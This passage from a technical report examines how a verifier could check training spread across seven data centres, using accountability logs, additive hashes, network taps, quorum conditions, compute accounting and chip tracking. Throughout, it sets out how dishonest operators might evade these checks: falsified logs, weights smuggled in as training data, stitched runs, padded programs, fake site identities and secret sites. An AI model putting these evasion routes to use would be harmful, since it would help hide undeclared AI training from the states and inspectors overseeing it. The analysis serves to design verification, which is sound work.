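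2. Site 5 uses these to recompute the hash of site 3's new entry. If the signature doesn't fit, it discards the message. Otherwise it logs the message as received and includes site 3's authenticator in the entry.
3. Site 5 sends back an acknowledgement with the corresponding items from its own log.

Each site can now prove that the other logged the message. Neither can fake a log entry for a message it never received, because the entry would lack the sender's authenticator.

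Site 3 could still keep two versions of its log and show one to site 5 and the other to site 6. To prevent this, every machine has witnesses, which are other machines that check its log. Sites 5 and 6 forward the authenticators they receive from site 3 to site 3's witnesses. The witnesses then ask site 3 for all entries between the lowest and highest numbers in those authenticators. The entries must form a single chain that matches every authenticator, which is impossible if site 3 has shown two versions of its log. The witnesses also look through site 3's log for authenticators from other sites and pass them to those sites' witnesses, so that site 3 can't protect an accomplice by withholding them.

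Finally, the witnesses start a correct copy of the program from a saved state, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the log. This works only if the program is deterministic and the witnesses have the inputs themselves. A verifier that receives only hashes can match messages and check the chains, but somebody with access to the data has to do the replay.

This works only if the site or at least one of its witnesses is honest. With $f=2$, two witnesses per site are enough. Site 3's witnesses should come from outside operator A, and the verifiers could also act as witnesses.

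### What the witnesses can prove

PeerReview calls a machine "exposed" when somebody holds proof against it that anyone else can check. It calls a machine "suspected" when the machine hasn't answered a request, until it answers. If the assumptions hold, no honest machine is ever exposed, and none remains suspected forever.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, later divided all possible faults into four classes and proved that only the first two in the table can be detected in general. The table's examples from training are not from the paper.

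| Class | Example | What honest sites can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Site 3 signs a slice that differs from its commitment | Proof against site 3 |
| Omission | Site 5 never acknowledges a slice | Suspicion of site 5 |
| Ambiguous | The average is wrong, and nobody kept the separate updates | Somebody is at fault, but not which site |
| Non-observable | Site 3 trains another model on spare chips and sends no one the results | Nothing |

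Evidence of an omission is never conclusive on its own, because the missing message may still arrive. If everyone knows the longest time a message can take, the honest sites can treat it as omitted once that time has passed. Detecting omissions also takes more messages. With at most $f$ faulty machines, the most efficient method may need up to $f+2$ messages for each original one to detect commission faults, and up to $3f+4$ to detect omissions too. For $f=2$, that is four and ten messages, which hardly matters when they contain only hashes.

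PeerReview offers a partial solution when site 3 says it sent a message and site 5 says nothing arrived. Site 3 gives the message to site 5's witnesses, who pass it on, and site 5 must then either acknowledge it or refuse in front of several parties. This is harder in the running example, where a slice of a model with 12 billion weights takes up almost 7 gigabytes and operator A would want to encrypt it so that only site 5 could read it.

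These checks miss some false records. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its messages follow the protocol, so exposing it takes other evidence, such as readings from a second station nearby. The same is true of a site that invents training data and logs them properly. PeerReview also enforces only the rules as written, so if the declared plan lets each site choose its own data, training on strange data isn't a fault.

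Faults that affect no honest machine go undetected, because the only evidence is in messages between dishonest ones. This matters to a verifier looking for an undeclared training run, since a run confined to dishonest machines is one of the most important cases to detect. Haeberlen and colleagues regard such faults as "of little practical relevance" because the dishonest machines behave correctly towards everyone else, which is a reasonable view for an email service.

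### Hashes that can be added

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov illustrate ambiguous faults with a small sum. Two machines each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which adds them and reports 23 to a fourth. The fourth machine can detect an error, since the total can't exceed 20, but any of the other three could be at fault. An averaged update poses the same problem on a much larger scale, and the verifier can't even detect that the total is wrong.

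An additive (or homomorphic) hash makes the total checkable. It satisfies

$$H(a) + H(b) = H(a+b)$$

for any two vectors $a$ and $b$. The verifier can add the hashes of all committed updates and compare the result with the hash of the published total, without seeing any update.

Suppose three sites have updates with only two coordinates, and let $H(x,y) = 7x + 11y \bmod 31$, the remainder after division by 31. The last column of the table uses a second hash, explained below.

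| | Update | $7x+11y \bmod 31$ | $2^x 3^y \bmod 23$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | (4, 1) | 8 | 2 |
| Site 2 | (2, 5) | 7 | 6 |
| Site 3 | (3, 3) | 23 | 9 |
| The three hashes combined | | 7 | 16 |
| Hash of the true total | (9, 9) | 7 | 16 |

The published average is (3, 3). The verifier multiplies it by three to get the total, (9, 9), and hashes that to get 7. The three committed hashes add up to 38, which also leaves 7 when divided by 31, so the check passes. If somebody had published (3, 4) instead, the total would be (9, 12), whose hash is 9, and the check would fail.

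This first hash is easy to forge. Raising the first coordinate of the average by 11 and lowering the second by 7 leaves the hash unchanged, so the false average (14, −4) would pass. One remedy is to choose the coefficients 7 and 11 at random and keep them secret until everyone has committed. Another is to put the numbers in exponents, as in $2^x 3^y \bmod 23$, and combine hashes by multiplying them. The three hashes 2, 6 and 9 multiply to 108, which is 16 modulo 23, the same as the hash of (9, 9). If 23 were replaced by a number hundreds of digits long, finding two vectors with the same hash would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible on ordinary computers.

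### VeriFL

*VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues) uses such hashes in federated learning, where many clients train on private data and a central server adds up their updates. The clients don't trust the server to add correctly. In the original protocol, each client commits to the additive hash of its update. After the server publishes the total, the clients reveal their hashes, combine them and compare the result with the hash of the total. Each hash is the same small size however large the model is, so the check adds very little communication.

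In May 2022 the VeriFL team learned of a flaw in their security proof. An additive hash always gives the same output for the same vector, so anyone who can narrow an update down to a few possibilities can hash each one and see which matches. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in “VeriFL”* (Guo, 2022) repaired this by hiding the updates behind random masks. Each client commits to the seed of its mask, then sends the masked update and its additive hash. The server publishes the masked total, which everyone can check against the hashes, before the clients reveal their seeds and subtract the masks. With seven clients and a threshold of five, the proof covers a dishonest server and any two dishonest clients, and the protocol can also finish if two clients drop out.

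The verifier in the running example has neither the updates nor the average, so it would need a slightly different procedure, which isn't in these papers. Before the exchange, every site commits to the additive hash of its update. Afterwards, it reports the additive hash of the total it received. If at most two sites are faulty, three matching reports include at least one from an honest site that hashed the total correctly. The verifier then combines the seven committed hashes and compares the result with the hash in the matching reports. If site 3 committed to one update and sent another, the check fails. The verifier can't tell from the failure whether site 3 sent something false or another site averaged wrongly, so it has to match the individual messages to find out.

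Additive hashes would also help with a ring all-reduce, where most messages are partial sums and match no single site's update. If site 3 adds its own slice to a partial sum and passes the result on, the additive hash of the outgoing message must equal the sum of the hashes of the incoming message and the committed slice. The verifier can check every step around the ring this way.

Hashing with exponents is slow. At an assumed ten microseconds per weight, hashing 12 billion weights would take one processor core 33 hours, or a thousand cores two minutes. Two minutes seems tolerable once every 500 steps but not at every step.

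### Recent successors

Newer schemes are mostly attempts to reduce this computing time. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same arithmetic as the first hash in the table, with secret coefficients and two servers that check each other. For an update of 20,000 numbers, a client's work takes 18 milliseconds and verification takes 9.5. If these times grew in proportion to the size of the update, the client's work would take about three hours for 12 billion weights, and verification about an hour and a half, though training processors would presumably be much faster.

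Zhou assumes that clients follow the protocol and that the two servers don't collude. A server that colludes with a client can get a forged total accepted. Rival operators can hardly accept those assumptions. Drawing the coefficients only after every site has committed would be safer. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* draws its random direction this way.

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) also criticises the reliance on servers that don't collude. It describes LightVeriFL, a 2024 scheme that reduces the clients' work by checking several rounds in one batch. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) combines ordinary masking with authenticators that add up in the same way as the hashes, so clients can check the server without revealing their updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) goes further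 by supporting robust averaging rules on encrypted updates, and participants can verify the outputs before using them.

These schemes have often turned out to be flawed. Besides the flaw in VeriFL, Zhou lists one earlier scheme with known problems and one that other researchers have broken. A verifier would be better off with a simple check that many people have examined, even if it is slower.

### Fixed-point sums and false updates

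Additive hashes work on whole numbers, and floating-point sums don't obey the identity. In the earlier example of a machine that keeps three digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, but the additive hashes correspond to the exact total, 100.8, so the check would fail even if everyone was honest.

The sites therefore have to do the averaging in fixed-point arithmetic. Each site multiplies its update by an agreed factor and rounds the results to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. In units of 0.1, the example becomes 1,000 + 4 + 4 = 1,008. The modulus has to be large enough that the total never wraps around. With seven sites, values between −1 and 1, and a factor of $2^{24}$, the total stays between about −117 million and 117 million, so a modulus above 235 million is enough, and this fits in 32-bit numbers. Local training can stay in floating point,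 because only the exchanged updates need to add up exactly.

A dishonest site can still choose enormous values that make the total wrap around. Guo notes that the repaired protocol doesn't prevent this or stop a client from submitting a false update. A correct sum shows that the average came from the committed updates, but the hashes would still add up if site 3 had committed to an update from undeclared data.

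### Hashing the traffic itself

So far, every record has come from the sites, so if sites 3 and 5 were both dishonest, they could agree to log matching entries for a message that was never sent. A network tap, a device on the cable that hashes passing traffic, gives the verifier a record that neither site wrote.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two versions. In the stronger one, the auditor owns the tap and installs it on the links between machines. In the weaker one, a programmable network card in the trainer's machines does the hashing and signs its results. The card is easier to deploy, but an adversary who tampers with its firmware or supply chain could falsify the record.

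Their toy example connects the two kinds of record. Machine 1 holds the first layer of a small network and machine 2 holds the second. Machine 1 publishes the Merkle root of its activations and sends the activations to machine 2, while the tap publishes a Merkle root of the message. The auditor then picks random positions in the activations. For each, the trainer must prove that the same number appears at that position under machine 1's root and at the corresponding byte under the tap's root. A trainer that faked the computation would also have to send matching traffic over the real cable.

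The two roots use different hash functions. The tap uses SHA-256, which hardware can compute at network speed. The trainer uses Poseidon, which is much slower in hardware but takes about a hundredth of the computation to check inside a zero-knowledge proof. The taps also can't capture traffic between processors inside one server. That is a serious gap for checking a whole training run but matters less for messages between sites, which have to leave the building.

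### A gateway without a shared trusted processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at the boundary of the data centre, through which all traffic entering or leaving must pass. The gateway hashes the content of that traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the content. Later the verifier picks a hash, and the operator has to bring the matching data to a secure facility that checks the data without revealing them.

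Two hostile states would struggle to agree on a chip for this job. The operator would fear that a chip from the verifier leaked secrets, and the verifier would fear that a chip from the operator produced false hashes. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each side its own processors and letting the other side monitor their output through passive optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre without electronics.

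The verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything this processor sends to the verifier, and the operator recomputes the hashes from its own data to confirm that nothing else got out. A second device, which the operator controls, releases the hashes at regular times so that their timing can't carry a message. Another splitter copies that device's output to the verifier's processor, which checks that the device hasn't altered the hashes. Neither side can interfere with the copy that the other receives.

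To leave less room for hidden communication, the gateway also evens out the timing of the traffic and rewrites the parts of each packet that the operator could otherwise choose freely. Some of the new values must be unpredictable, so both sides generate them together, just as rival governments could jointly draw a sample for replay.

Storage seems affordable. For 100,000 processors answering users' questions for a year, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Disks for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of what such a data centre costs, and grouping more packets under each hash would make the hash record much smaller. Synchronising seven sites produces far less traffic. With 12 billion 32-bit weights, each site sends about 82 gigabytes per butterfly all-reduce, or 82 terabytes in 1,000 synchronisations.

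Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their analysis covers traffic from finished models and leaves taps inside the data centre to later work. The gateway shows only the traffic that passes through it, so the verifier still needs guards and inspections to rule out other ways for data to leave the building. An undeclared computation could also run inside without sending its results anywhere.

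### A tap at each end of a link

Synchronisation traffic leaves one data centre and enters another, so the gateways at both can record the same message. Suppose sites 3 and 5 each have a tap, and let $x$ and $y$ be different hashes. We worked out the comparison below for this report.

| Site 3's log | Tap at site 3 | Tap at site 5 | Site 5's log | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $y$ | $y$ | $y$ | Site 3 logged something other than what it sent |
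| $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $y$ | Site 5 logged something other than what arrived |
| $x$ | $x$ | $y$ | $y$ | The data changed on the way, or a tap is faulty |
| $x$ | $y$ | $y$ | $x$ | Both sites logged the same false message |
| No entry | $y$ | $y$ | No entry | The sites exchanged undeclared data |

Signed messages already settle most cases like the first two. The taps help most with the cases in the last two rows, where comparing the sites' logs with each other would find nothing wrong. One tap would be enough to expose these cases, and the second protects against a faulty or dishonest tap. If two rival governments each run one of the taps, neither has to rely on the other's record alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, recommends a similar precaution at a single location, with several simple taps from separate supply chains that hash the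 same traffic and compare results.

Speed should be less of an obstacle when tapping links between sites than inside a data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an openly designed tap that can hash more than 400 gigabits per second, which doesn't exist yet. Google's training run across four regions used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and companies already sell taps that can handle much faster links.

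Encryption is a harder problem, because operators normally encrypt traffic between data centres and an encrypted message has a different hash from the original. If the sites encrypt from end to end, both taps record the same encrypted bytes and the hashes can be matched, but connecting those bytes with an update requires the key. Cankaya and colleagues have the operator store the keys and give them to the secure facility when the verifier challenges a hash. They would prefer to put the tap where the data centre has already removed the outer encryption. With two sites, both operators would have to choose equivalent points, since otherwise one tap might hash the original and the other the encrypted version.

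The verifier also has to know which packets belong to which slice of the update. NCCL, NVIDIA's software for exchanging data between processors, has no fixed public format for this. The order of the bytes depends on its settings and on the method it uses to combine gradients, and with the ring method the packets contain partial sums. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the mapping from packets to tensors (the arrays of numbers the model works with) one of the three problems on their critical path. They suggest a modified NCCL with a documented format, a small program that gives the tap a standard copy of each message, or an official mode from NVIDIA. The working draft proposes that the operator supply a list of which hashes cover which objects. The verifier doesn't have to trust the list, because a wrong entry will fail when the secure facility recomputes the hash.

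Packets on long links get lost and sent again, so the tap at site 3 may record a packet twice and the tap at site 5 only once. For their hashes to match, the taps would have to reassemble the message before hashing it, or hash each numbered piece separately and ignore repeats. Matching hashes by round and piece number also avoids relying on the sites' clocks, which may disagree.

OP-12 starts from the difficulty that different parties control different parts of a link between operators. A link between sites 3 and 5 begins in operator A's building, crosses a telephone company's network and ends in operator B's building. If the taps are at the ends, the verifier needs no access to the middle, but it needs both operators' permission and some way to inspect each tap.

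The arrangement would still be partly useful if an operator refused taps. The seven sites form 21 pairs. If operator C allowed no taps at sites 6 and 7, ten pairs would still have a tap at both ends and another ten would have a tap at one end. Only the link between sites 6 and 7 would have none, and there the verifier would have to rely on two logs from the same operator.

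## When the limit on faulty sites cannot be trusted

Two logs from one operator may be no better evidence than one log, and the same is true of weight hashes. With a fault bound of $f=2$, the verifier accepts any hash that three sites report. If one operator runs three sites and orders them all to report the same false hash, the verifier will accept that hash if their reports arrive first. The proof of the threshold is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that at most two sites are faulty.

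### Sites that fail together

Schneider assumes that machines fail independently of one another, as do Castro and Liskov. To see how much depends on this, suppose each of the seven sites has a 5% chance of being dishonest. If each site decides separately, the chance that three or more are dishonest is about 0.4%. If the operators decide for their sites, and each operator has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance is 5.2%, because A alone is enough. (The 5% is invented.)

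Sites can also fail together without anyone lying, for instance because they run the same faulty software. An old remedy is to have separate teams write the same program and take a vote on the programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written independently. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

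Voting on hashes makes the problem worse, because honest sites' hashes match only if their results are bitwise identical. The easiest way to ensure this is to give every site the same chips, software and settings, which also makes the sites more likely to share a fault. RepOps would let them use different types of GPU, but a bug in RepOps could affect them all.

### One party posing as several

An operator with too few sites to win a vote could invent more. If A registered the building at site 3 as three separate sites, the verifier would receive nine reports, five of them from A. Each invented site needs only a signing key, since it can copy site 3's hash.

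John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* shows how hard it is to stop one participant from posing as several without a central authority that checks identities. One defence is to make all participants solve a computing puzzle at the same time, so that nobody has time to solve a second one for a false identity. But a participant with ten times the minimum computing power can still pass as ten participants. The puzzle therefore gives little protection when the participants are data centres, which differ greatly in size.

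A verifier of training can act as the central authority. Large data centres are few, so inspectors can visit each one before the run and register its key. Establishing who controls each one is harder. If A moves site 3 into a new company that it secretly owns, inspectors will find a real data centre with its own staff and key.

### Listing the groups that might collude

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, replace the single limit $f$ on the number of faulty sites with a list of groups of sites that might be faulty at the same time. Unlike a single number, the list can show that sites 1, 2 and 3 might lie together while sites 1, 4 and 6 probably wouldn't. They assume only that at least one group on the list contains all the faulty sites. Sites might share a group because they are close together, have the same administrator, or use identical hardware and software. The usual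 assumption that at most $f$ sites are faulty is the special case in which the list contains every group of $f$ sites.

The verifier now accepts a value only if the sites that reported it don't all belong to one group, so at least one of those sites must be honest.

This rule is safe, but the honest sites must also be able to satisfy it. Let $P$ be the set of all sites, and suppose the sites in group $Z_1$ lie. The remaining sites are honest, and the verifier will accept their value unless they all fit inside another group $Z_2$. A vote therefore always succeeds if no two groups together cover all the sites:

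$$Z_1 \cup Z_2 \neq P \quad \text{for any two groups on the list.}$$

This condition replaces $n \ge 2f+1$. A verifier without a reliable deadline may also have to decide without reports from an honest but slow group, so it needs the stricter condition that no three groups cover all the sites:

$$Z_1 \cup Z_2 \cup Z_3 \neq P \quad \text{for any three groups on the list.}$$

This replaces $n \ge 3f+1$, and it is also the condition for sites to reach Byzantine agreement among themselves without signatures.

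Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer found the same two conditions for a harder task, secure multi-party computation, in which parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* shows, without cryptographic assumptions, that if dishonest parties only spy on the others, the task is possible if and only if no two groups cover everyone. If they can also lie, no three groups may cover everyone. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* shows that with cryptography, the two-group condition is enough even against liars. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, shows that a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message, has a similar effect if the parties accept a negligible chance of error. Sites that send signed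 hashes and meet deadlines can build such a channel.

Malkhi and Reiter need an even stricter condition, that no four groups cover all the sites. They study storage services, where the client reading a value may contact different servers from the client that wrote it. The writer may have missed one group, the reader may miss another, and a third may lie, so the remaining servers must not all fit inside a fourth group. A verifier that gets signed hashes directly from every site doesn't need this condition.

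### The seven sites under different owners

Suppose any one of the three operators might be dishonest. Operator A runs sites 1 to 3, B runs sites 4 and 5, and C runs sites 6 and 7. No two of these groups cover all seven sites, so a trusted verifier can still decide by vote. It accepts a hash once sites from two operators have reported it. Sites 4 and 6 would be enough, but sites 1, 2 and 3 would not, because A runs all three. At synchronisation 500, sites from all three operators reported the common hash, so the verifier can accept it and conclude that site 7 is faulty.

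The three groups together cover all seven sites, so without signatures the sites can't reach agreement among themselves. This is the same problem as the three parties with one liar, with operators as the parties. With signatures and deadlines they can agree, and an outside verifier can trust the resulting list if sites from two operators confirm it.

The table applies the two conditions to other arrangements of the seven sites.

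| Who might be faulty at the same time | Can a trusted verifier always settle a vote? | Can the sites agree without signatures? |
|---|---|---|
| Any two sites | Yes | Yes |
| Any one of four operators, with 2, 2, 2 and 1 sites | Yes | Yes |
| Any one of three operators, with 3, 2 and 2 sites | Yes | No |
| Operator A alone, or B and C together | No | No |
| Either of two operators, with 4 and 3 sites | No | No |
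| The only operator | No | No |

If A sold site 3 to an independent company, the sites could agree without signatures, even though the number of sites would stay the same. If B and C had the same owner or relied on the same faulty software, the vote could fail.

If two operators disagree, the four sites run by one could report one hash and the three run by the other could report another. The majority only shows which operator has more sites. The verifier knows that at least one operator's reports are wrong, but needs another method, such as recomputing the disputed step, to find out whose. This works if one of the two operators is honest.

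If one operator runs every site, all seven reports could come from a single computer, so comparing them gives a verifier no protection against a lie. Google's training run across four regions had a single owner, so this case seems important in practice.

The groups may be larger still in an agreement between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a government that gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI developers to collude against a foreign verifier. If A, B and C are all companies in that country, all seven sites belong to one group, and counting operators is no better than counting sites.

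### Broken chips and late reports

An honest site may have a broken chip while a different operator is lying. Enlarging the groups, for instance to A's three sites plus any one other, would allow for this, but two groups could then cover all the sites between them. For example, one could contain A's sites plus site 4, and the other C's sites plus site 5.

This is too pessimistic, because a broken chip, like a missing report, removes a vote from the correct hash without adding one to A's. *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*, by Brazitikos and Zikas, similarly treats honest parties that lose messages separately from parties that lie.

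In the example, one broken or late site doesn't stop the verifier from accepting the correct hash. Even if A lies and site 4 has a broken chip, sites 5, 6 and 7 still report the correct hash and belong to two operators. But if both of C's reports are missing, the verifier has three false reports from A and two correct ones from B. It can't accept either hash, so it has to wait or ask for recomputation.

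### Deciding which groups to list

The list of groups is an assumption, just as $f$ was, although a verifier can check parts of it against company ownership and purchase records. In *Quorum Systems*, Szabo proposes that only coalitions whose members have an incentive not to collude should be able to disrupt a protocol. In the example, A and B could together get a false hash accepted, so their rivalry has to be stronger than any interest they share. It may not be, because operators who train a model together all want the model and might all benefit from hiding the use of banned data.

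An attacker could also use the list to choose which companies to bribe or hack. Malkhi and Reiter describe a variant in which clients don't need to know the list, partly to reveal less to attackers. But this variant needs more servers in each read, and a treaty body would probably have to justify its assumptions to the states it inspects anyway.

The verifier could also publish whose sites would have to be faulty for a hash to be false, which doesn't require choosing $f$. For synchronisation 500, the common hash is false only if sites run by all three operators are faulty.

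### What agreement on a log leaves open

Even if the list of groups is right and every honest site agrees on every log entry, the logs could still describe work that nobody did or leave out other work done at the same sites. An operator could also have other sites that never report.

Baker and colleagues treat these as separate goals of verification. Their framework covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and also includes checking whether honestly declared work follows the rules. The table relates their goals to the sites' hashes.

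| What the verifier has to establish | Goal in Baker and colleagues | What the sites' hashes contribute | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs describe work really done | 1.A | They fix the claims, so that a replay can test them | Replay, network taps, checks of code and data |
| The declared work obeys the rules | 1.B | They identify the model and data to test | Evaluations that don't leak the model |
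| The logs include all large uses of declared sites | 2.A | They fix how much work each site declares | Measurements of how much the chips were used |
| No large undeclared site exists | 2.B | Nothing | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence |

A careful cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose a verifier would detect false log entries with 99% probability, undeclared work at a declared site with 80%, and a secret site with 10%. The chance of catching the cheat is about 10%, and better ways of combining hashes wouldn't raise it. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could also combine small violations, such as some unreported work at declared sites and some at a secret one.

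### False logs that pass a replay

An operator could train a model elsewhere on undeclared data, hide the finished weights in the declared "training data", and declare a program that copies them into the model. All the sites that ran the program would report the same hashes, and anyone who replayed it would get the same result. The verifier therefore has to check what the program does as well as whether its results are reproducible.

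Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the program to have the structure of gradient descent:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1,\dots,g_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_W L\left(f_{W_i}(X_i)\right).$$

Here $W_i$ stands for the weights at step $i$, $X_i$ for the batch of data, $f$ for the network, $L$ for the error measure and $g_i$ for the gradient. The update rule $u$ receives only gradients, so it can't copy weights directly from the data. The verifier would run each part in isolation, recompute the gradient with a different program known to be correct, and perhaps limit $u$ to 10,000 characters of code. In DiLoCo, the verifier would also have to account for the step that averages the sites' updates. A cheater could still try to hide something in the network or the error measure, so these need the closest inspection.

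An operator could also join parts of several training runs and present them as one. Every segment except those at the joins would pass a replay, so a small random sample would probably miss them. Low-compute checks on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, are more promising. Other checks test whether the initial weights and the data order were random, and whether the model has memorized recent data as well as expected. Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have done only limited testing of these methods and could still discover new attacks. The data order also cannot be random when the model generates its own training data as it learns.

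These checks need the weights, code and data, not just their hashes. They would have to run in a facility both sides trust, or on chips that protect the data from both sides.

### Work missing from the log

Neither hashes nor replay would reveal a second training run on site 3's spare chips. To discover it, the verifier has to compare how much computing the site declared with how much its chips could have done.

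Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, the verifier measures how many chip-hours a site used, for instance with electricity meters, and calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

$$\text{explained chip-hours} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed used for the model's useful operations. Suppose site 3 runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, and the site declares $1.44 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for all 10 million chip-hours. At 50%, it accounts for only 8 million, leaving enough to run 2,000 chips on something else for the whole period.

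The result therefore depends heavily on the utilisation the verifier expects from the site. If the verifier expects 50%, an honest site that achieves less will look suspicious, but if it expects 40%, a site that achieves 50% can hide a fifth of its capacity. Utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software, although around 50% is common in training. Training at several sites may make utilisation harder to estimate, because chips sometimes wait for slow links.

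The verifier could also check whether a chip's power use over time matches the declared work. A cheater might try to imitate the expected power pattern, or add pointless operations to the declared program to explain the extra chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose inspecting the program for such padding but consider this difficult. Compute accounting seems better suited to finding large undeclared runs than small ones.

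*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a different approach for chips that have no declared role in training. An inspector divides them into groups of, say, 128 and limits the data that can pass between groups. The chips can still answer users' questions in text, but the groups can't exchange gradients fast enough to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors can check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. However, methods like DiLoCo reduce the communication that training needs, so a limit that works today may not work for long. The seven sites in the example need to exchange training updates, so this approach could only help with their other chips.

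### Sites that never report

Hashes from sites 1 to 7 cannot rule out an eighth site. The techniques that let seven data centres train one model also make hidden data centres more useful, because a dishonest operator no longer has to keep all its chips in one place.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers clusters of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide it among ordinary data centres. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. Even if spreading training across them made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to break an agreement could afford it. The report therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for secret buildings.

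Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from there to registered data centres, count random samples and install cameras to make sure none leave. This wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use, which are not in any central register. Governments would have to find those through declarations, company records and intelligence.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training can be spread over small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Unilateral methods, such as satellite images and spying, can reveal the broad shape of another state's computing infrastructure but not reliably what its computers do. To check what the computers do, they propose cooperative verification, in which the inspected state helps to prove its compliance. This would involve installing special-purpose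 verification hardware in data centres and building another data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

Combining hashes could be useful inside such a system, but only for declared sites. If one of the seven sites sent its updates to a secret eighth site, a network tap might record the traffic, but there might be no traffic to record if the eighth site trained a separate model.

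### What independent checks can restore

Bringing in a rival is the most direct way to make the voting assumption more believable. With two operators, an independent third party that repeated the disputed computation would give the verifier a deciding vote. The rival would need access to the relevant data and may have a motive to make false accusations, so it should have to show the exact step that went wrong. Rival governments could also witness the hashes without access to any training data, but neither arrangement would reveal a secret site.

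Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier repeat computations on devices from several suppliers, because hidden backdoors in the devices would then have to be coordinated to go unnoticed. This may also expose ordinary faults that affect only one type of chip. But different chips often round differently, and Knight and Leveson's results suggest that even independently made systems will share some faults. Using different hardware also does not stop A from ordering all its sites to lie.

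Measurements from outside the sites' computers can partly restore confidence that the logs are complete. Power meters can reveal large amounts of undeclared work if their readings are reliable. The operator would need to inspect the meters for spying devices, and the verifier would need seals or cameras to detect tampering. But meters can't reveal work at a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

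People who work for the operator might reveal a secret site or a false log. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names 529 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, and neither figure is likely to include everyone who builds or maintains the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. A government could still use a small, closely watched team, and such a team will become more capable as AI takes over more of the engineering.

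Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three layers each had an independent 40% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it is 78%. If all three failed in the same circumstances, the chance would be only 40%. Interviews and whistleblower programmes both depend on someone being unwilling or unable to keep a secret, so their failures are probably correlated. A verifier can therefore overestimate the protection from several layers by assuming that they fail independently, as can happen with several sites.

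### A cheat who can't afford to be caught

A reasonable chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating that a verifier can't prevent. In 2007, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced to cryptography the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to be caught. Their protocols guarantee at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, that the honest party will detect an attempt to cheat. The protocols are for two parties, so they don't need an honest majority.

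In the running example, replaying a random 5% of rounds gives a deterrence factor of 5% for one false round. As with *OVIG*'s deposit, the loss from being caught must be more than 19 times the gain from cheating. For 14 false rounds, the chance of detection rises to 51%, and a loss slightly smaller than the gain is enough to deter cheating. A cloud company that would lose its licence and most of its customers if caught may not dare to falsify even one round. This protection works even if the company owns all seven sites, provided that someone else performs the replay and the company can't predict which rounds will be checked.

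However, replays deter cheating only if a dishonest operator expects others to recognise a failed replay as cheating. On the earlier estimate, broken chips alone would cause three or four mismatches during a run if other sites repeated 5% of the rounds. A dishonest operator could claim that its false round was another hardware fault. Reliable hardware and a rule for investigating every mismatch therefore strengthen deterrence, even if the verifier doesn't replay more rounds.

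Deterrence also applies only to violations the verifier has some chance of finding, so replay does not deter a secret training run. And if a state plans to finish a powerful model and then leave the agreement, a replay that exposes its cheating six months later may do it little harm.
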